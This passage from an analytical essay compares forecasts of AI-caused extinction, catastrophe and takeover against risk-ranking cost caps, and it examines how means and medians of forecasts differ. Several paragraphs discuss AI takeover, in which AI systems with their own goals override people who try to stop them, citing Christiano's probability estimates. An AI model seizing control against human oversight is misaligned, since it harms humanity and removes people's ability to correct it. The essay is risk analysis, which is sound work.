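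Interpolating as before gives about 0.8% over twenty years with slow progress and 4.1% with rapid progress. Neither figure is a probability of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction by 2050 was 4% of the median for catastrophe among superforecasters and 22% among domain experts. If those proportions still hold, the panel's forecasts imply an extinction risk of 0.03% to 0.18% with slow progress and 0.17% to 0.90% with rapid progress. This conversion is rough because the ratio of a group's two medians doesn't show what any individual forecaster believed.

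Which scenario applies therefore matters about as much as the proportion. "Slow" means that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Experts have come to expect larger effects. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the share who think AI will most likely become the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53% between the first round and the eighth. The risk forecasts also predate the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced within about a month that autumn. Those results make the slow scenario look harder to defend for mental tasks, but they are little evidence about physical ones.

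Newer surveys of researchers add less. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but a view about policy can't substitute for a probability. At a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median answer for extinction or severe disempowerment fell in the 40% to 60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap between this answer and the 2023 survey to who chose to attend and to changes in the question.

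The Forecasting Research Institute's older *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports estimates from 22 participants, recruited to include people who disagreed. The sceptical group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the concerned group put it at 20%. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the sceptics' figure is about 0.03% per twenty years. That is more than twice the reference cap, though an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone.

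### Takeover, catastrophe and extinction

Reports of "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for such estimates, often fail to distinguish these outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the 2023 survey's mean of 14.4% over a hundred years as extinction risk, although the survey's direct questions also included disempowerment.

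Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a clearer definition of AI takeover in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. In a takeover, AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots", and people who want to stop them are as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano called takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought it would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions, as *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) also reports.

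None of these is an estimate of extinction. Christiano said only that it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that large fractions of humanity would die, but calls literal extinction unlikely. If "unlikely" means a 10% chance given a takeover, then a 10% chance of takeover implies a 1% chance of extinction, more than eighty times the reference cap for a single year. The risk would fall below that cap only if the chance of extinction given a takeover were under 0.12%.

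The ranking can fail even if people survive an AI takeover, because it covers every catastrophic risk, including permanent rule by AI. If there is a 9% chance of a permanent takeover that leaves survivors but destroys half the value of their future, the expected loss is 4.5% of the loss from extinction. A 1% chance of equally bad human tyranny offsets only 0.5 percentage points of that. On these figures, the ranking fails even if extinction has zero probability. A defender of the ranking has to reject the takeover estimate, not just point out that takeover isn't extinction.

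Lesser catastrophes matter for the same reason. The superforecasters' 2022 figures imply at least 7.1 million expected deaths from AI catastrophes before 2050, compared with 2.9 million from extinction. The systemic loss in the reference case is equivalent to only one million deaths.

### Where the ranking survives

The table compares twenty-year extinction estimates with four caps. For the LEAP panel, it uses the extinction ranges implied by the panel's catastrophe forecasts. "Depends" means the cap falls inside the range.

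| Estimate | Over twenty years | Reference case, 0.012% | World incomes, 0.09% | Permanent tyranny, 0.51% | Tractability ratio of 100, 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.024% | Fails | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.03% to 0.18% | Fails | Depends | Survives | Survives |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 0.17% to 0.90% | Fails | Fails | Depends | Survives |
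| Domain experts, 2022 | 0.87% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Survives |
| AI researchers' mean, 2023 | 3.1% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Anthropic researcher, 2026 | Above 10% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The 3.1% in the fifth row includes disempowerment as well as extinction. If extinction made up less than about two fifths of that figure, the ranking would still hold under the last cap. However, that cap applies only to a ranking of where to spend the next dollar.

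One well-known estimate falls below even the reference cap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%, without giving a time window. If he meant a century, the twenty-year figure is below 0.002%, and the ranking holds easily. It holds for any window longer than about seventeen years.

The two harms can also be compared using only the LEAP panel's forecasts. The median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. If those two produce a tenth of world output, the loss of income and freedom, calculated as in the democracy row of the first table, is $40 trillion. A 25% chance of that is an expected loss of $10 trillion, the same as the systemic loss in the reference case. The extinction range for rapid progress gives an expected loss of at least $140 trillion.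 The systemic loss would be larger if the United States were one of the two countries or if the new regimes were permanent, and smaller if the countries might have become authoritarian without AI.

### Means and medians

When estimates are equally credible, expected loss depends on their mean. The median is the middle forecaster's estimate, however far away the others are. Suppose nine forecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.001% and a tenth puts it at 1%. The median is 0.001%, far below the reference cap, but the mean is 0.10%, eight times the cap.

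In a small group, the choice between the mean and the median can determine whether the group's estimate exceeds the cap. The tournament had 88 superforecasters, according to Grace and colleagues. If 87 had answered zero and one had answered 1.1%, the median would have been zero, but the mean would have been above the reference cap.

Real surveys show the same pattern at higher probabilities. In 2023, the 1,321 AI researchers who answered one of the direct questions gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question had no time limit, but if both were twenty-year figures, the favourable next-dollar cap of 8.5% would fall between them, and the ranking would be consistent with the median but not the mean.

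Using the mean isn't always right, because a few careless or mistaken answers can dominate it. A government with reason to trust some forecasters more than others should give their answers more weight. If it gives the tenth forecaster in the example a weight of 1% instead of 10%, the mean falls to 0.011%, just below the reference cap, so the conclusion depends on how much that forecaster should be trusted.

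Rounding adds to the difficulty, because a respondent who thinks in whole percentages has to choose between 0%, which is below every cap, and 1%, which is above most of them. Surveys that record such answers can identify people who think extinction is fairly likely, but they can't distinguish 0.01% from 0.1%, and most of the caps for people now alive lie in or near that range.
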